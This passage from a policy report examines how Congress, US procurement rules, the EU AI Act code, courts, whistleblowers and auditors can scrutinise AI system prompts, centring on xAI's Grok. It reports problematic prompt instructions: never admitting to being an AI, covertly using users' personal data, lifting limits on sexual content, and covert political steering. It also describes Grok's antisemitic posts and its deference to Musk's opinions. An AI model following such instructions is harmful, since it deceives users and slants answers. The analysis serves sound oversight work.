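xAI apparently never gave one. Later in 2025, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, who led the letter, told a Senate hearing that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions". The exchange is in Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using*. Wagenheim, in *Senate Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI*, reports that xAI responded to the lawmakers' concerns by releasing an updated chatbot. Both accounts can be true, since a new version of Grok doesn't explain who reviews its prompt.

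Members of Congress can write to any company, but the company need not reply unless a committee or chamber subpoenas it, and none is known to have done so here. Another group of lawmakers wrote to Musk that month to express "grave concern about the internal actions that led to this dark turn", according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). xAI seems to have faced no consequences for its silence. Axios noted that it had won a $200 million contract with the Defense Department the week before Rosen's letter. In 2026 six Democratic senators, three of whom had signed the letter to Musk, wrote to the Pentagon instead to ask whether it had reviewed Grok's past incidents.

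### Government buyers

Government agencies have leverage that a letter lacks because, as customers, they can refuse to pay. Two days after the lawmakers wrote to Musk, President Trump signed an order on AI purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

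This comes close to a ban on covert steering. A developer can slant the assistant and still comply with that sentence, but only if it makes the slant easy for users to see. The weakness is that the government decides what counts as neutral. The only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, so an administration could use the rule to push a developer's prompt toward its own politics.

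The order directs the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications, test results or other documents. It doesn't require anyone to disclose the prompt, though Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to do so for compliance.

Detailed rules followed in December 2025 in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every agency that buys a language model must request four things:

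- the vendor's policy on acceptable use
- summary documents about the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way to report biased answers

System prompts are on a second, optional list that agencies can use if they decide they need more information. An agency can ask how the prompt tells the model to respond when the facts are incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, which probably include some Pentagon systems. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticizes the rules for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts.

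A standard contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" any system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior. The department can withhold payment if a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time. Subcontractors have the same duties, but contracts for running the department's laboratories are exempt for now.

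The clause lets a contractor describe a prompt without handing over the text, and a description could easily leave out one awkward line. It also requires advance notice of material changes to the model, its training data, its safety policies and its content moderation, but it doesn't list system prompts. A political edit to a prompt may or may not count as a change to one of the listed items.

The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, was still consulting on its own AI clause in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to provide documents. A vendor could try to use that exemption to withhold its system prompt.

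Even a strict clause would cover only the product that the agency buys. xAI could give the government a neutral prompt and leave a different one in the bot on X. There is also no public sign that any agency has demanded a prompt under these rules or ended a contract over one. A government that wants the product has little reason to look for a breach. At the hearing, Rosen cited a WIRED report that the White House had pressed the General Services Administration to approve Grok. She asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to promise that agencies would not use AI that spreads antisemitic conspiracy theories. He replied that the administration would carry out the order.

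### The European Union

The European Union asks developers for the system prompt itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers prompts.

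Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain how the company intends the model to behave, including by "providing the system prompt". The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most. OpenAI and Google don't publish the prompts of their chat assistants, but under the code they have agreed to show system prompts to a regulator.

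The code doesn't specify which prompt a company must provide when it uses one model in several products. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that it means the prompts of all the company's own products, and that these must match the ones in use. Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suggests three ways for the AI Office to check:

- ask the company whether the prompts it submitted are up to date
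- compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, while remembering that these can be unreliable
- request documents on how the company prevents unauthorized changes

The last of these would give an outside body the answer that Congress didn't get, but it is Chan's reading of the code, and the Commission may not share it. He also ties the duty to systemic risk, and his example of a dangerous edit is removing an instruction to refuse questions about weapons of mass destruction. He thinks Grok's instruction to take a non-partisan view could reduce the risk of manipulation, so the code may cover political instructions too. But a mild slant on taxes would be hard to present as a systemic risk.

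The code's reporting schedule is also slow compared with the pace of prompt edits. A company must update its report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model's tendencies have changed materially. For its most capable models, it must do so at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed. In July 2025, xAI was editing one of Grok's prompts about every three days, which would mean about 60 edits between two six-monthly reports. The code requires a changelog for the report but not for the prompt.

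Until 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office could only receive information and hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

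Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. This power could matter more for prompts than the code of practice does. The lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts came from code outside the prompt file, so an inspector who saw only the submitted prompt would have missed them. An inspector with the code could look for the text the model actually receives, without relying on the company for hardware proof, which no major assistant maker provides.

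Musk can't revoke these powers as he can xAI's own promises. He could only comply, fight the Commission in court or withdraw Grok from Europe. But the Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers on a system prompt yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, but that investigation concerned sexualized images and was opened under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

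### Courts and the cost of publishing

Those images also led to the first known lawsuit in which Grok's published instructions could cost xAI money. After Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, criticized Musk and Grok in January 2026, X users had Grok make sexualized images of her without her consent. In June she sued xAI at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. The law firm Slaughter and May believes it is the first claim of its kind under English law.

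JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* describes the system prompt as central to the claim. Asato's lawyers quote instructions that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". They argue that these led Grok to accept requests that other chatbots would refuse, and that xAI is legally responsible for how it designed, trained and instructed the model. GDN Online reports another quoted line, which lifts restrictions on fictional sexual content with dark or violent themes. The two lines about restrictions also appear word for word among the examples that Lin and colleagues took from public collections of prompts. The most likely original source is xAI's repository.

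Because xAI's prompt was public, her lawyers could quote it in the claim. If it had been secret, they would have had to start the case with little besides the images to argue that xAI had designed Grok to allow them. They could have asked for internal documents only later.

A published prompt line is better evidence of what a company wanted than of what caused a particular image. xAI could argue that the fault lay in the model's training or its image filters, and the claim alleges that the company weakened earlier filters. To show that the line mattered, someone would have to run Grok with and without it, as xAI did with its old instructions in July 2025. Publication can also help a company's defense, since xAI could cite another line in the same prompt that told Grok not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. When these reports appeared, xAI had not filed a defense.

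Asato wants damages and an order requiring xAI to take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can't produce such images of her. A court order would bind the company whatever its owner wanted. Courts don't always need the system prompt to issue such an order. JURIST reports that a court in Amsterdam barred Grok from making such images in the Netherlands in March. According to Slaughter and May, a 2026 act makes it a crime under English law for individual officers as well as companies to make or supply tools for generating intimate images without consent, with up to three years in prison.

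In the clearest case of a court punishing people for a prompt, cited by Lin and colleagues, a Shanghai court sent two developers to prison for writing and changing system prompts so that their AI companion app would produce prohibited content for profit. Lin and colleagues conclude that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the prompt. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one criminal case about banned content, and it may not hold in other countries.

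None of these cases makes it easy to sue over political steering. Asato can sue because the images are of her. If a hidden instruction made Grok favor one party's tax plans, millions of people would read slightly slanted answers, but no single reader could easily show a loss. A politician might sue for defamation if an assistant made false statements about them, and Slaughter and May note that Google already faces a defamation claim in the United States over its AI search summaries.

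Asato's case gives companies a reason to keep their prompts secret, because a published prompt can be used as evidence against them. The case can't be why xAI stopped updating its repository, since the updates ended in November 2025, about two months before the images appeared. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed it, though, and a cautious one might advise publishing only the harmless parts of a prompt. But a company that expects outsiders to quote its prompt in court has a reason to write a better one. Secrecy also protects companies less than it seems to, because prompts leak and courts can order their disclosure.

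On balance, liability probably deters companies from publishing their system prompts as long as publication is voluntary, because a company that hides a bad instruction is harder to sue than one that publishes it. Requiring every developer to disclose its prompts, at least to a regulator or a court, would remove much of that advantage.

### What a former employee can reveal

A former employee can sometimes tell outsiders things that published prompts don't show, such as who gave an order and who objected. Devin Kim's June 2026 lawsuit illustrates how much such a witness might add, though its claims are so far only allegations.

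According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok could spread discrimination or information about weapons of mass destruction. The complaint is aimed at xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, who allegedly fired Kim without a clear explanation. It also accuses Ba of trying to avoid EU-required safety testing for Grok Code 1, a programming model. Kim is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for damages.

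According to Kim, Ba was defying Musk's instructions to follow the law and put safety processes in place. If so, the obstacle at that point was a senior executive, not the owner, and xAI's rules failed in the ordinary way, because someone with power inside the company didn't follow them. But this account also helps Kim's case, since an employee carrying out the owner's instructions looks more clearly wronged. It doesn't cover whether Musk wanted his own edits to the prompt reviewed.

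Kim's suit reached the public nine months after he left, and the reported claims don't concern prompt edits. Whistleblowing is therefore a slow enforcement tool, and it depends on someone being willing to risk a job. The EU code offers a little support by listing, among its examples of a healthy risk culture, a company that doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. Bloomberg reports that Kim complained to his supervisors, so on a strict reading the example would not have covered him, even though xAI had signed the chapter.

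### Independent auditors

Auditors can read system prompts before a scandal occurs, if they can obtain them. Lin and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by applying AISPA, a method for judging whether the instructions in a system prompt serve users, to the 88 commercial products in their sample of leaked and published prompts.

First, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 marked every passage that seemed to protect users or work against them, under eight headings that included truthfulness, manipulation and political neutrality. Six trained people then checked the marks. Finally, three experts reviewed the remaining passages, and a passage counted as "problematic" only if all three agreed.

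In the paper, 34 of the 88 products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. The paper reports a review of 3,249 instructions, and its final data set has 2,420 labels, 2,346 of them protective and 74 problematic. The affected products therefore usually had only one or two problematic lines. One product's prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI. Another told it to work a user's personal information into answers without explaining that it had access to that information.

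The most common problems concerned users' control over what the assistant does, and came largely from coding tools and other agents that act without asking first. Most of the problems weren't political steering. The experts set aside 29 passages as a gray area, including instructions to avoid "woke" answers. Reviewers agree fairly easily that an AI shouldn't pose as a human, but are less likely to agree on what a neutral prompt would contain.

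The results for Grok show that such an audit can miss problematic behavior. Grok 2's prompt had six problematic instructions, Grok 4's had none, and Grok 4.2's had two. Yet Grok 4, whose prompt would have passed, was the version that searched for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions, apparently because of its training.

The study's reliance on leaked prompts has other limits. The texts may be out of date, and products with strong defenses against extraction are probably underrepresented, so a company that took care to hide a slanted prompt would be less likely to appear in the sample. Bias is also a concern because Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the first selection of passages, and Anthropic came out best, with an average of 0.1 problematic instructions per product. The human reviewers could add passages that Claude had missed, which reduces this concern but doesn't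 remove it.

Lin and colleagues propose that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors before release, so that outside scrutiny doesn't depend on leaks. The auditors would keep the text confidential and judge it against common standards. A prompt that passed could earn a public certificate, and if a prompt failed, its developer would get a report on what to fix. The table compares this proposal with the EU's reports and with full publication.

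| | Confidential audit (proposed) | Report to the EU's AI Office | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the prompt | The auditors | The regulator's staff | Anyone |
| What the public learns | Whether the prompt passed | A summary at most | The text |
| After an edit | The certificate is out of date until the next audit | The company updates the report if the change is material | The company posts the new text |
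| Tool instructions and trade secrets | Can be included | Can be included | Companies usually leave them out |
| Who can end it | The company, if audits are voluntary | EU lawmakers | The company, if publication is voluntary |

A confidential audit would suit the parts of a prompt that companies are least willing to publish. Auditors could read the search tool's instructions, where an order to ignore certain sources would probably appear, without revealing them to competitors. Companies would also find an audit easier to accept than publication because it would not give their critics material for a lawsuit.

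For covert steering, though, publishing the prompt is a better check than having auditors certify it. People disagree about what counts as politically neutral, so the public would have to trust the auditors' judgment as well as their honesty. People with different politics can read a published prompt and judge it for themselves, and reporters can rerun it, as the New York Times did with Grok's. A certificate would also soon be out of date if the company edited its prompt every few days, unless the auditors saw each edit before it took effect.
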